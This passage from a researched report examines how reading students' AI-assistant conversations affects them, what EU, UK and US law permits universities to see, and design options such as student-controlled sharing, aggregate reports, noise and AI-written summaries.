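Neither meta-analysis can show how monitoring AI conversations affects workers, because both teams finished searching for studies before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Half of the studies Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier. Ravid and colleagues class monitoring of thoughts and feelings, such as reading personal email, as the most invasive kind, and note that few studies had examined it. An AI conversation often records someone's thoughts in more detail than an email does. The averages for keystroke and call monitoring may therefore understate the effects on people whose prompts a manager can read, but nobody has measured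 the difference.

### What made monitoring less harmful

Ravid and colleagues found a correlation of .24 between openness about monitoring and favourable employee attitudes, including a sense of fairness and of support from the employer. Only two samples measured whether openness also reduced stress, too few for an estimate. A clear notice may therefore improve students' attitudes to a dashboard without reducing their stress.

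A stated purpose also seems to help. Schlund and Zitek's fourth experiment asked 814 adults to imagine working in telephone sales, with either software or a person analysing some of their calls. When the purpose was evaluation, people expected less autonomy under the software than under a person. When the purpose was feedback to help them develop, that difference disappeared, and people were less inclined to quit under either kind of monitoring. But these jobs were imagined, and the evidence from existing studies is weaker. Siegel and colleagues found no reliable difference between monitoring for performance and unexplained monitoring, and they had too few studies of developmental monitoring to judge it properly.

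None of these experiments tested what happens when an employer states one purpose for monitoring and then uses the data for another. Universities would often face this problem. Support staff might promise students that their data will be used only to help them, but a tutor could still bring it into a dispute, as some Open University tutors did. Students who heard of such a case would have little reason to believe later notices about how their data is used.

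Control mattered about as much as openness. Employees who could influence how or when they were monitored thought the monitoring was fairer (a correlation of .26) and felt that it invaded their privacy less (−.15). This kind of control is narrower than a say in designing the system, since an employee who can pause a recording has some control even if management chose the software, the measures and who sees them. More invasive monitoring, which recorded more or gave people less control, also correlated with worse performance (−.22), though this comes from only six samples.

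Adding feedback to monitoring may not help employees. In Siegel and colleagues' analysis, monitoring systems that gave employees feedback were associated with more stress than systems that gave none (.27 against −.02) and with lower satisfaction (−.31 against −.10). Feedback reminds people that they are being monitored and shows them when they fall short. The secondary school students who felt anxious about ChatGPT's constant suggestions for revision may have had a similar experience.

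The analysis did not separate feedback that only the employee could see from feedback that a manager could also read. The argument for private feedback rests mainly on the studies of acceptance, in which people minded tracking less if no human saw the results. Those studies support showing a summary only to Ruta, though she might not enjoy reading "concept support high" every month.

### What carries over to students

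Some of these findings probably apply to students with little change. Many laboratory participants were students, and Schlund and Zitek's two Zoom experiments used university participants on a creative task similar to planning an essay. It is reasonable to expect monitoring to raise students' stress modestly, especially for doctoral students, who would be observed for years, but not to expect it to improve their work in general. Monitoring is more likely to help teachers prevent one specific act, such as submitting a chapter that the AI wrote, provided they can identify it as reliably as Restaurant Guard identified stolen cash.

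Students and employees gain from good conduct in different ways. A waiter who stopped stealing could earn more in tips the same evening, from customers who had never seen the theft report. A student who stops asking the AI for finished paragraphs may learn more and eventually get a better grade, but only after months. Her grader may also have read the log, and if he has already decided that she relies too much on AI, her better chapter may not change his mind.

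Leaving is also harder for students than for employees. Waiters with a record of theft often left, presumably for other jobs. A doctoral student who leaves because of a misleading flag may lose her funding, two years of research and the reference she needs to start again. So students have more reason than employees to hide or conform.

Employees can sometimes bargain over monitoring through a union, and in many countries they have legal rights that students lack or hold in a different form. Students rarely have a union that negotiates over software. Doctoral students with employment contracts are a partial exception, and the students at Northeastern showed that people can win by acting together without formal bargaining. Employees with some control over monitoring thought it fairer, so students who have none may well resent it more than the average employee does.

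The largest difference between workplaces and universities concerns mistakes. An employer usually pays people to do something they already know how to do, and may reasonably want fewer errors. Students enrol because they can't yet do the work. In the analysis by Ravid and colleagues, five samples included a measure of learning, and the estimated effect of monitoring on it was −.01, with a plausible range from −.10 to .09. That rules out a large effect in those settings, which is somewhat reassuring for universities. But it is weak evidence about a student who stops asking basic questions for a whole year, because the harm would take longer to develop than most experiments last.

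The factory workers could test a new technique in an afternoon and count the phones they made. Ruta might spend three weeks on a statistical method from another field and find that it doesn't suit her data. If her conversations were private, she would go to her supervisor knowing why the method had failed, which is useful and might fill a paragraph of the thesis. His dashboard would show only that the methods chapter had stayed at 60% for a month.

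## What does the law allow institutions to see?

Suppose the graduate office, while preparing Ruta's second-year review, asks to read her 23 conversations to check whether she is making progress. In the European Union, the office would struggle to justify reading them routinely, and British law is similar. In the United States, it could probably read them if the university's own policy counted progress checks as part of the office's job. Legislators wrote most of these rules before students had AI assistants, so these answers apply general law on personal data and education records to AI conversations.

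### Consent and purpose in EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. That includes Ruta's prompts, and almost certainly the session summaries and the amber dot. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar question in the case of Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant who had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. It held that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them are both the candidate's personal data.

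A university needs a legal ground to use such data, and consent is a doubtful one. Consent is valid only if freely given, and the GDPR's preamble warns against relying on it where there is a clear imbalance of power, especially when the organisation is a public authority. In 2019 the Swedish data protection authority fined a municipality 200,000 kronor because one of its schools had used facial recognition to record 22 pupils' attendance. The school had asked for consent, but the authority considered the pupils too dependent on the school for their consent to be valid. Ruta depends on her university at least as much, and she might fear that refusing would make her look as if she had something to hide.

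Vendors leave this problem to their customers. ConductAtlas' *Enterprise Administrator Content Access and Logging* reproduces an OpenAI clause that makes ChatGPT Enterprise customers "responsible for obtaining and maintaining all necessary consents" from users whose content administrators may access. The clause establishes who must ask for consent, but it does not ensure that a doctoral student is free to refuse.

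A public university would more likely rely on its public task, since national law makes it responsible for training and examining doctoral students. It would not need Ruta's agreement, but it could use only the data that the task requires. The office could ask for a draft chapter, a timetable or a meeting, any of which would show her progress better than a question she asked at midnight about random effects. Ruta could object to the reading, and the university would then have to stop unless it had compelling reasons to continue.

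The GDPR's principle of purpose limitation also limits function creep. If the university introduced the assistant to help students write, checking their progress is a new purpose, and the university must show that it is compatible with the old one. Compatibility depends on factors such as the link between the two purposes, Ruta's relationship with the university, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for her. Most of these would weigh against a review that could end her doctorate. However, a university can announce "monitoring progress" as a purpose from the start. Purpose limitation would then protect Ruta much less, and the main question would be whether the office needs to read her conversations at all.

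Health information needs stronger justification than ordinary data. If a student tells the assistant about her depression, the log contains health data, but the office cannot know this until it has read the conversation.

### Impact assessments and the right to a copy

Before introducing a supervision dashboard, a university in the EU would almost certainly have to do a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned and the measures that would reduce them. European regulators have published nine warning signs and consider two usually enough to require an assessment. Ruta's dashboard has at least three, because it scores people, monitors them systematically and covers people in a weaker position than the university. But the university writes the assessment itself and usually does not have to publish it. It must seek the views of students or their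 representatives only "where appropriate".

The right to a copy may be more useful to Ruta. She can ask the university for the personal data it holds about her, and it normally has one month to answer. The copy should include the summaries as well as the transcripts, so she could see that the assistant had described her questions as "repeated" and "basic". She could also ask the university to correct the claim that she had doubts about continuing.

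She might not find out who had read them. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on a request from a man who was an employee and a customer of Pankki S, a Finnish bank. He wanted the names of the colleagues who had looked at his customer data. The court held that he was entitled to know when and why they had looked, but normally not who they were if they had acted on the bank's instructions. Ruta's university keeps no access record, so it may not be able to tell her even when they were read.

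The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone. In another 2023 ruling, on credit scores, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives it relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, if a university committee almost always followed a dashboard's ratings, the university could not defend itself simply by pointing out that the dashboard was advisory and that people had voted.

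Compensation is harder to obtain. ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest of European court rulings, describes a Danish case about a stolen laptop that held data on some 20,000 residents of a municipality. Denmark's Supreme Court rejected the residents' claims because nothing showed that anyone had opened the data, and because fear counts as damage only if it is proven and has an objective basis. Without an access record, Ruta would also struggle to prove that anyone had opened her log.

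### The fine on Amazon France Logistique

The central question in a French case about warehouse workers was how much monitoring is too much. Amazon France Logistique runs Amazon's large warehouses in France, where employees use hand-held scanners to record each item they store or pack. The company turned the scans into measures of each person's work quality, productivity and inactivity, and kept them all for 31 days. On 27 December 2023 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined the company €32 million.

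According to *Employee monitoring* (2024), the CNIL accepted that the business could justify using scanners but objected to three measures. One recorded an error when an employee scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last. The other two tracked interruptions of ten minutes or more and of one to ten minutes, so an employee might have to justify any pause. The CNIL also found that managers did not need a month of detailed data to coach or assess someone, and that statistics for each employee, added up over a week for example, would be enough.

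Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, found all three measures lawful and cut the fine to €15 million. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*, the court reasoned that the 1.25-second measure was meant to catch storage errors and did not force anyone to work at a particular speed. The ten-minute measure ignored short pauses, and the third applied only immediately before and after scheduled breaks.

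The court nevertheless upheld the finding on storage. Amazon used the data for several purposes, including coaching, planning and appraisal, but could not show why these required keeping every measure for 31 days. The company did not contest other violations. For example, several people shared one account for the video surveillance software, which made it harder to trace who had viewed the footage.

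The ruling gives universities some room to monitor students, because the court accepted quite detailed monitoring where each measure had a narrow purpose. But a university that downloads its AI conversation logs and keeps them until students graduate, in case they prove useful, would be making much the same mistake as Amazon. It would have to explain why it needed each kind of data for each purpose, and an annual progress review would hardly justify keeping the questions a student asked at midnight. A court might also be stricter with conversations, which are far more personal than scanner data.

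### What the EU AI Act adds, and when

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems, so it concerns the software that produced "concept support high" more than the official who reads a transcript. The GDPR still applies to both.

Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The "wellbeing check-in suggested" on Ruta's dashboard probably doesn't violate this ban. The European Commission's guidelines, published that month, limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a person's way of typing. Software that detected distress from Ruta's words, which reveal more than her typing rhythm, would therefore be allowed under the ban, while software that detected it from the rhythm would not.

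The Act also lists high-risk uses of AI, which are legal but come with duties. In education, these include systems that evaluate learning outcomes, decide admissions or detect cheating during tests. In employment, they include systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The education list has no equally broad entry for monitoring behaviour, so a vendor could argue that a dashboard showing students' activity is not high-risk because it does not evaluate their learning outcomes. The same argument would fail for a dashboard showing employees' activity. The vendor would have a weaker case with Ruta's dashboard, because it rates her grasp of concepts.

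These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for education and employment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm also lists a deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. In the official text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that deadline appears in a paragraph about systems already on the market before the start date. A public university that bought its dashboard in 2026 could therefore have until 2030 to comply, while one that bought a newly launched product in 2028 would have to comply from the start. This gives universities and vendors a reason to introduce dashboards before December 2027.

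The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the main duties of an organisation that uses a high-risk system, which include assigning competent people to oversee the system and keeping its automatically generated logs for at least six months. The Act makes this minimum subject to data protection law, which addresses the apparent conflict with the Amazon ruling. The logs are also meant to show how the system operated, and a university could usually show that without keeping every word a student typed.

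The same article treats employees and students differently. An employer must tell both the affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. A student has a right to know if such a system makes or assists decisions about her, but the university does not have to tell student representatives. The European Commission's *Recital 92* adds that employers' existing duties to inform and consult staff about AI remain in place. Another clause, included in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets countries give workers stronger protection against employers' use of AI and lets unions negotiate it in collective agreements, but it does not mention students.

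Students do share one useful right with employees. According to *Deployer obligations*, by the Austrian regulator RTR, anyone significantly harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Because this right depends on the high-risk classification, Ruta probably cannot use it before December 2027.

### The United Kingdom

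The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU and has amended it since, so the doubts about consent and necessity are much the same there. The EU AI Act does not bind a British university that uses a dashboard only in the UK.

In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, published guidance on monitoring workers. The ICO says employers should tell staff what they monitor and why, use the least intrusive method that works, and assess the impact first if the risks are high. It considers consent usually unsuitable, because workers may feel unable to refuse. In the guidance, "workers" includes contractors, gig workers and volunteers.

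Most British doctoral students are not employees, but many teach for pay. A student counts as a worker under the guidance when she uses the university's AI assistant to prepare a seminar she is paid to teach, but not when she uses it for her thesis. Although the general law protects her in both cases, she can cite detailed guidance to the university only for her teaching.

The ICO applies the general law to educational institutions. In 2024 it reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, which had introduced facial recognition for canteen payments without first assessing the impact. The school had assumed that pupils consented unless their parents opted out.

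British law lets people obtain most data about themselves, but not confidential references for education or employment. Ruta could therefore obtain the amber dot, but not the letter in which her supervisor relied on it.

### FERPA and its enforcement in the United States

The main American law is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974, which applies to schools and universities that receive federal education funds. It covers records that directly relate to a student and are maintained by the institution or someone acting for it. Conversations stored in a university's managed workspace probably qualify, while those in a personal account do not.

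Under FERPA, a university generally needs a student's written consent to disclose her records, but not to share them with its own officials who have a "legitimate educational interest". The university defines this term itself in a notice it sends students every year, usually as needing the record to do one's job. Checking a doctoral student's progress easily meets that definition, so the graduate office could probably read Ruta's log. FERPA does not require the university to consider whether a draft chapter would be enough. It does require the university to use reasonable methods to keep officials from seeing records in which they have no such interest. Duke's rule, which requires high-level approval for access to conversations, is much stricter.

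Under FERPA, a university must let students inspect their records within 45 days of a request, and students can ask it to correct anything inaccurate or misleading. It usually does not have to provide a copy if the student can come and look. It must record many disclosures to outsiders, but not the times its own officials open a record, so Ruta would not have been entitled to an access record under FERPA either.

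Students also cannot sue under FERPA, the Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002). A Gonzaga student needed a certificate of good character from the university to become a teacher. A staff member overheard a conversation suggesting that he had committed sexual misconduct, contacted Washington state's teacher licensing agency and named him. He learned of this only when the university refused the certificate. A jury awarded him more than $1 million, including $450,000 for the FERPA violation, but the Supreme Court threw out the $450,000, holding that the law gave him no right he could enforce in court. Students can complain to the Department of Education, whose ultimate penalty is to withdraw federal funding. No university is known to have lost its funding this way, and the penalty would hurt other students more than the official who looked at the records.

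### Colorado's new rules

State student privacy laws mostly protect schoolchildren, but Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act is broader. It replaced the state's 2024 AI law on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

In *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) lists education among the areas that Colorado's new AI law covers. An organisation must notify people before it uses automated output in an important decision about them. If the result is unfavourable, the organisation has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role in it. The person can then have wrong data corrected and ask for "meaningful human review". Individuals cannot sue, and until 2030 an organisation generally has 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can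 act.

The Act applies only when the software's output materially influences the decision. *科羅拉多州將辦AI監管聽證會 聚焦就業工具與隱私保護* (林, 2026) compares two possible tests for this, which the attorney general's office published in August 2026. Suppose a committee sees Ruta's amber dot and ends her funding. Under the test that is stricter for universities, the state would presume that the dot had influenced the decision, because it concerned her, the committee had seen it and the outcome matched it. The university could rebut this by showing, for example, that the committee had written down its own judgement before opening the dashboard. Under the more lenient test, the dot might not count if independent evidence had played a significantly greater part and the committee had the authority and expertise to assess that evidence.

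The office published a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for a narrower presumption of influence and at least a year to comply after the final rules appear (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The privacy group EPIC wanted stronger rules, and Student Defense, a legal organisation for students, commented on AI in higher education. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the earlier law has suspended enforcement. The Chamber's later comments treat 1 January as the date by which businesses must be ready.

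Whichever test the state adopts, the Act concerns automated output, so an official who reads all 23 conversations and forms an unfavourable opinion without using software seems to fall outside it.

### What employees can do together

Most of the rights described so far belong to individuals, so Ruta would have to exercise them against the university that will examine her. Employees in many European countries can leave this to a representative body. In Germany, a company needs the agreement of its works council, which employees elect, to introduce technology that can monitor staff. If the two sides disagree, a conciliation board decides. Public universities have staff councils with similar rights, though the rights vary by state.

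A Hamburg labour court applied this rule to ChatGPT in January 2024. An employer had allowed staff to use the chatbot through their own private accounts, and the works council wanted to stop it. The council lost because the employer could not see who used ChatGPT, when or for what. In a managed account the employer may be able to see all of this, so by the same reasoning a works council might be able to insist on negotiating.

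A dispute in the German state of Hesse shows how differently the law can treat staff and students in the same classroom. In 2020 the state's education ministry allowed pupils to follow lessons by video. It asked each pupil or their parents for consent, but not the teachers. The teachers had a staff council that could challenge the ministry on their behalf, and it went to court. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a general state rule on employee data could not justify the video lessons unless it contained specific safeguards for staff.

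The EU's Platform Work Directive offers some of the most specific protection. It covers people, such as food couriers, who find work through apps. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision systems to process data about workers' private conversations or their emotional or psychological state. Unlike the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition, this rule does not depend on biometric data. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives about such systems, and larger platforms must pay for an expert to advise the representatives.

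If universities had to follow the same rules, Ruta's "wellbeing check-in suggested" would probably be illegal. It would be harder to decide whether her conversations with the assistant counted as private, since the university provides the tool and she uses it for her work.

Student unions can campaign, and in the Netherlands students sit on university councils alongside staff. The GDPR also lets a person authorise a non-profit data protection organisation to complain on their behalf, so Ruta would not have to confront her university alone. But a German works council can hold up a dashboard until the university agrees to terms, and students generally have no such power.

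Doctoral students in the same office can have different protections. If one has an employment contract and the other a scholarship, a staff council may be able to negotiate over what the dashboard shows about the first. The second has to write to the data protection officer herself, even if she uses the same AI assistant and works on the same project under the same supervisor.

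## How can access to the records be limited?

The law would require Ruta's university to justify reading her conversations, but it leaves most of the software's design to the university and its vendor. Designers have proposed several ways to limit what a supervisor sees, ranging from sharing nothing until the student sends it to letting staff open a transcript without asking her. Researchers have tried only a few of these designs, all with small groups.

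### Letting the student decide what to send

Ruta's university copied the layout of the doctoral supervision blueprint by Susnjak and colleagues but dropped the student's controls. Under the original design, she would control her private store, and her supervisor would receive only what she forwarded or set a rule to send.

Ruta might forward the assistant's explanation of random effects to her supervisor and ask whether it was right. He could correct it and attach a "behaviour patch", a short instruction that shapes the assistant's later answers. A patch might list sources to use, or make the assistant ask her questions before it answers. This would let him influence her private conversations without reading them. The system would also keep each patch, so Ruta would have a written record of what her supervisor told her to do, which she lacks now. But he could also use a patch to restrict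 her. If he thought a second-year student should know basic statistics, he could tell the assistant not to explain it, and she would probably ask a different chatbot.

Progress summaries are off by default in the blueprint. Ruta could switch them on by setting a goal, such as a finished methods chapter, and a threshold, such as 80% complete. When she reached the threshold, the assistant would draft a summary with links to the relevant files, and she would decide what to include. The system would send her supervisor only the summary and the links, and she could change or cancel the rule at any time. Her question about people who leave a doctorate would have reached her supervisor only if she had included it.

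Susnjak and colleagues checked the design only against the research literature, so it is unknown how many students would send anything.

The blueprint's rules on deletion and logging also conflict. Students may delete items from the store, but the system logs every action and source, including each change to a threshold. Susnjak and colleagues want these logs because a student could lower a threshold to appear further along than she is, and because supervisors should be able to reconstruct how the assistant reached a recommendation. If Ruta deleted a failed analysis, a log entry might still show that she had run one. A university that built the system would have to decide whether deleting an item also deletes its log entries. One reasonable rule would be to show supervisors an item's history only after the student has forwarded the item, and to delete the history of any unforwarded item when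 the student deletes it.

Students also have less control over their records if refusing to share them has consequences. If eight of the nine epidemiology students send a summary every month, the ninth student's silence will be noticeable. Susnjak and colleagues describe a detailed workflow for exchanges that a student starts, but not for requests from the supervisor, which a student would find hardest to refuse. A department could reduce the pressure by asking every student for the same short report once a term, so that nobody stands out by sending less.

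The blueprint also gives supervisors a way to check what a student understands without a log. From time to time, the student explains a result or repeats a key step with the assistant switched off or limited. Ten minutes of this would have shown Ruta's supervisor that she understood random effects, when his dashboard had led him to believe she didn't.

### Totals for the whole class

A design that shows only totals gives students no choice, because the software counts everyone, but it hides who did what. In *From Prototype to Classroom*, Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides (2026) describe an AI tutor for quantum computing that they used for a semester at Old Dominion University in Virginia. Students could ask it about lecture videos, mathematics and code. The researchers deliberately kept the chats from the instructor so that students could make mistakes and ask questions they might not raise in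 class.

The instructor could instead question a second AI system, an analytics assistant, which worked only from information about the lessons and totals that other software had prepared. It never returned individual transcripts and could not write its own database queries to look for them. These limits protect the records better than an instruction to be discreet would.

The analytics assistant found that a group of students had stopped watching the second module's lecture at around the 42nd minute. All four exercises covered single quantum bits, and the lecture moved on to systems of several quantum bits at the 44th minute. Students had apparently watched until they could do the exercises and then stopped. The instructor added exercises on the later material, which improved the course without anyone having to name a student or read a conversation.

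But the class had only five students, and the published account sorts them into four types, including a "passive consumer" who produced more than a thousand video events, no code and almost no chat. The instructor could probably identify that student. The analytics assistant also didn't report only totals. It described single pieces of work, such as one exercise that failed because of a wrong variable name.

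The restriction applied to the instructor's screen, but other people could still read the chats. The researchers reviewed the 75 logged exchanges for errors, and their paper reproduces part of one student's conversation. The excerpt is about the mathematics of functions and would not embarrass anyone. However, the instructor had also designed the system, so the protection in this course depended partly on one person keeping the roles of instructor and designer separate.

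### How a total reveals one student

Even an accurate total with no names can expose someone. Suppose that ten students in a department held an average of 12 AI sessions each in March. The dashboard lets a viewer filter the report by type of enrolment, and one of the ten is the only part-time student. The nine full-time students averaged 10 sessions. The part-time student therefore had:

10 × 12 − 9 × 10 = 120 − 90 = 30 sessions

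The viewer needs no special access or technical skill. Rounding both averages to whole numbers does not help much, because the same subtraction still places the student between about 20 and 40 sessions, well above everyone else's average. A viewer can make the same inference without a filter by comparing the monthly reports from before and after a student joins or leaves the department.

The usual protection is a minimum group size, below which the software shows nothing. American states that publish school results used minimums of 5 to 30 students, most often 10, according to NCES's *Statistical Methods for Protecting Personally Identifiable Information in Aggregate Reporting* (2010), a guide from the US education statistics agency. Workplace software uses similar minimums. Microsoft requires administrators of its workplace analytics to choose a minimum of at least 5, according to its *Customize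 Viva Insights privacy settings*. Microsoft set the default for its Copilot usage dashboard at 10.

A minimum group size of ten would have hidden the average for the nine full-time students. But if the department had eleven students and ten were full-time, both groups would meet the minimum, and subtraction would again reveal the remaining student's figure. The software therefore has to check the size of each group and also refuse a report if its group differs from an earlier one by only a few people.

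Tables with a hidden number have a similar weakness. If a graduate office reports 31 amber ratings across three departments, shows 14 for one and 16 for another, and hides the number for epidemiology because it is small, anyone can work out that epidemiology has one. The solution in CSCU's *Data Disclosure Avoidance Guidance*, written for Connecticut's public colleges, is to hide a second number too. If the office also hid the 14, a reader would know only that the two departments with hidden numbers had 15 between them.

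A report on a large group can still reveal what each student did if they all did the same thing. For example, a report that all 40 students in a course asked for help with basic statistics reveals that each of them did. Combining details from several reports can also identify students. According to FPF's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies for State Education Agencies* (2026), a brief from an American privacy think tank, linked records can identify students even without their names. A supervisor who knows each student's year, topic and working hours already has much of the information needed to link the records.

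### Adding noise

A stricter protection is to add noise, which means the software changes each figure by a random amount before showing it. The best-known version is differential privacy, which limits how much any one student's data can affect what a viewer sees. A number called epsilon (ε) sets this limit. Removing any one student from the data can make a given result at most e^ε times more or less likely, which is about 2.7 times when ε = 1.

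Suppose the software counts at most 30 sessions per student per month, so that one student can change the total by no more than 30. A standard method adds noise to the total with a typical size of 30 ÷ ε. With ε = 1, the department's total of 120 would usually be wrong by about 30 and the average by about 3, so the dashboard might show 9 or 15 sessions instead of 12. A viewer who subtracted one report from another would be looking for a difference of 30 with a typical error of about 45, so the result could easily be 75 or less than zero.

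The noise protects the part-time student, but it also makes the report almost useless for a department of ten. In a course with 300 students, the same noise would shift the average by only about 0.1 sessions, which is too little to matter to a lecturer.

A viewer could also remove most of the noise by asking the same question a hundred times and averaging the answers. The software can prevent this by giving the same noisy answer each time and limiting how many different reports it produces. Each new report weakens the protection, so two reports with ε = 1 together allow a factor of about 7.4.

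Some employers already use Microsoft's Viva Insights, which shows each employee's personal figures only to that employee, unless the employee shares them, and adds random noise to the team figures that managers see. Microsoft says this makes it impossible to pick out an individual's activity. But differential privacy, the method it uses, only limits what a viewer can learn, and the limit depends on the settings. Microsoft's *Differential privacy*, a page about an older version of the product, makes the same claim, although it also describes the method as a balance between privacy and useful figures.

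According to PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer*, the US Department of Commerce banned adding noise to its own statistics, including the Census Bureau's, on 4 June 2026. The department prefers coarser figures, such as rounded numbers and ranges. The order does not bind universities, but a university that chose noise would probably have to explain to its staff why the dashboard was deliberately showing inaccurate numbers.

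### When the total is written in words

AI-written descriptions of a group are harder to protect than averages, because a sentence can include a detail from one conversation. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted made-up identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, in many of 3,000 artificial conversations. Software grouped the conversations by topic and described each group by quoting typical examples. Of the 52 groups that contained planted identifiers, 50 had at least one in their descriptions.

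Mehta then published only groups of at least 25 conversations and used software to delete anything that looked like an identifier. Leaks fell to zero, but the number of publishable groups fell from 54 to 32. The absence of leaks is partly due to the test's design, because the software was set up to recognise the kind of identifiers that had been planted. It would miss "a student who had counted eleven children twice", which would identify Ruta to anyone in her department.

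Mehta also points out that 25 conversations can come from fewer than 25 people. Ruta held 23 in one month, so with two more she would have met the minimum by herself. A university should therefore count students rather than conversations.

Grouped summaries can expose personal information even when a system has minimum group sizes and automatic privacy checks. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker could recover a person's medical history from summaries protected in this way in up to 65% of artificial test cases. Few supervisors would attempt such an attack, so for most universities the greater danger is a careless summary of a small group. The simplest protection is to publish counts of topics from a fixed list instead of written summaries.

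### Taking out the names

Microsoft's changes to Productivity Score show how quickly a company can remove individual data when it wants to. The tool scored organisations from 0 to 800 on how far they had adopted Microsoft's office software. In preview, it also showed individual users' names and their actions over 28 days. TechRadar's *Microsoft turns down individual tracking in workplace software following outcry* names the privacy researcher Wolfie Christl among those alarmed that employers could examine individual workers.

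After about a week of criticism, Microsoft (2020) announced that it was removing the names entirely. Five of the score's eight parts, including communication, meetings and teamwork, would show figures only for the whole organisation. The other three parts dealt with technical problems and kept device identifiers. A device can identify its user, as an assigned desk did at Northeastern, but a record of a failing laptop is weak evidence of how well somebody works.

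Microsoft said that it had never designed the score to rate individuals, and the fact that the score still worked without names supports this to some extent. A university could likewise check whether a supervision dashboard would still work without each of its columns. For example, if the graduate office can plan its workshops without knowing which students asked about random effects, the column of names serves some purpose other than planning workshops.

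In September 2021, Microsoft began hiding names by default in the related Microsoft 365 usage reports. A customer's global administrator could switch them back on, which no employer could do in Productivity Score, and Microsoft's help page *Activity reports* still gives the steps. Employees whose data appears in the usage reports depend on an administrator leaving that setting alone, and they may never learn that somebody has changed it.

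### Summaries in place of transcripts

*Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* presents MRDash, a dashboard from researchers at Kyushu University that gives teachers more detail than totals but less than transcripts. When a student asks an AI tutor for help within the course website, software filters the exchange, for example to remove sensitive information, before storing it. After each session, a second AI model analyses the dialogue and writes a report for the teacher.

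The second model sorts the student's prompts into types and groups them under planning, monitoring and optimisation. In a programming course these mean understanding the task, finding and fixing errors, and improving a solution. It then flags possible risks, such as copying and pasting answers, and summarises what the student was trying to do and where she had difficulty. The teacher also gets suggestions for following up.

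The researchers planned the dashboard with four instructors and two students, then showed a prototype to six instructors and eight students in a three-hour workshop. They filled the prototype with real data from 22 students and 230 sessions in a 2024 introductory programming class, and replaced the students' names. Participants explored it for about half an hour and rated it on a scale of 1 to 5.

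| Question | Instructors (6) | Students (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 4.50 | not asked |
| Useful to teachers, or helpful for learning | 4.50 | 4.00 |
| Saves time | 4.67 | not asked |
| Trustworthy | 4.00 | not asked |
| Acceptable for privacy, or comfortable with what is shared | 4.17 | 4.25 |
| Willing to receive such summaries | not asked | 4.38 |

These ratings are good, but the people who gave them had little at stake, since no teacher was using the dashboard to follow the eight students' own work. The instructors could not see the prompts behind a summary, so their trust ratings show that the summaries seemed plausible, not that they were correct. One instructor raised this problem. Ruta's supervisor would probably also have found "repeated help with basic statistical concepts" plausible.

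The students' comments are more useful than their ratings because they show where the limits should be. Students were willing to share an overall summary, their progress, the concepts they found difficult and how they reasoned towards a solution. One did not want to share "the specific conversation content or how many questions I asked", in case the teacher thought they had asked too many. Another wanted "immature ideas or incorrect hypotheses" to stay private. A third warned that using the summaries to accuse students of plagiarism would set students against teachers and make students less willing to use the AI.

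MRDash breaks some of these limits. Its class page lists each student's name and ID with the number of sessions, and the page for a session shows how many messages the student sent. Its risk marks cover copying and over-reliance on direct answers, and a teacher could use them in a plagiarism case. One instructor wanted to rank the list of students by different measures. Hiding the transcript protected the students' words, but the teacher could still compare and judge the students by name.

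Another instructor asked for an option to "inspect details for at-risk students". This is understandable, since a teacher who acts on a summary should be able to check it. A different instructor suggested letting students choose how much to show, which would solve the same problem while exposing less of their records. If a teacher doubted a summary, she could ask the student to open the logged conversation with her. Better still, the student could see the summary first and correct it, which would have let Ruta strike out "expressed doubts about continuing".

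The researchers did not observe MRDash in a real course, so they could not see whether teachers would use it fairly or whether students would ask fewer questions.

### What teachers ask to see

Schoolteachers in *Will It Teach as Intended?*, a September 2026 study of 27 middle school teachers in two American states, also generally preferred summaries, with the option of opening a student's history when the software flagged a problem. During summer workshops, they set up their own classroom chatbots and then discussed in groups what a dashboard should show. One wanted to know which step of a worksheet each student had reached and who was struggling. Others wanted live alerts, or a way to see when students had gone off task.

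*Will It Teach as Intended?* also gives reason for caution about limiting access by instructing an AI model. The teachers wrote a purpose and a set of rules for each chatbot, such as refusing to give direct answers, and then tested the chatbots. The researchers used an AI model to score how well the replies matched these instructions, after comparing its scores with human ratings on a sample. Only 19 of the 27 chatbots passed for following the rules, and 16 for keeping to the purpose. One teacher noticed that, under the same instruction, one language model gave away the answer and another did not.

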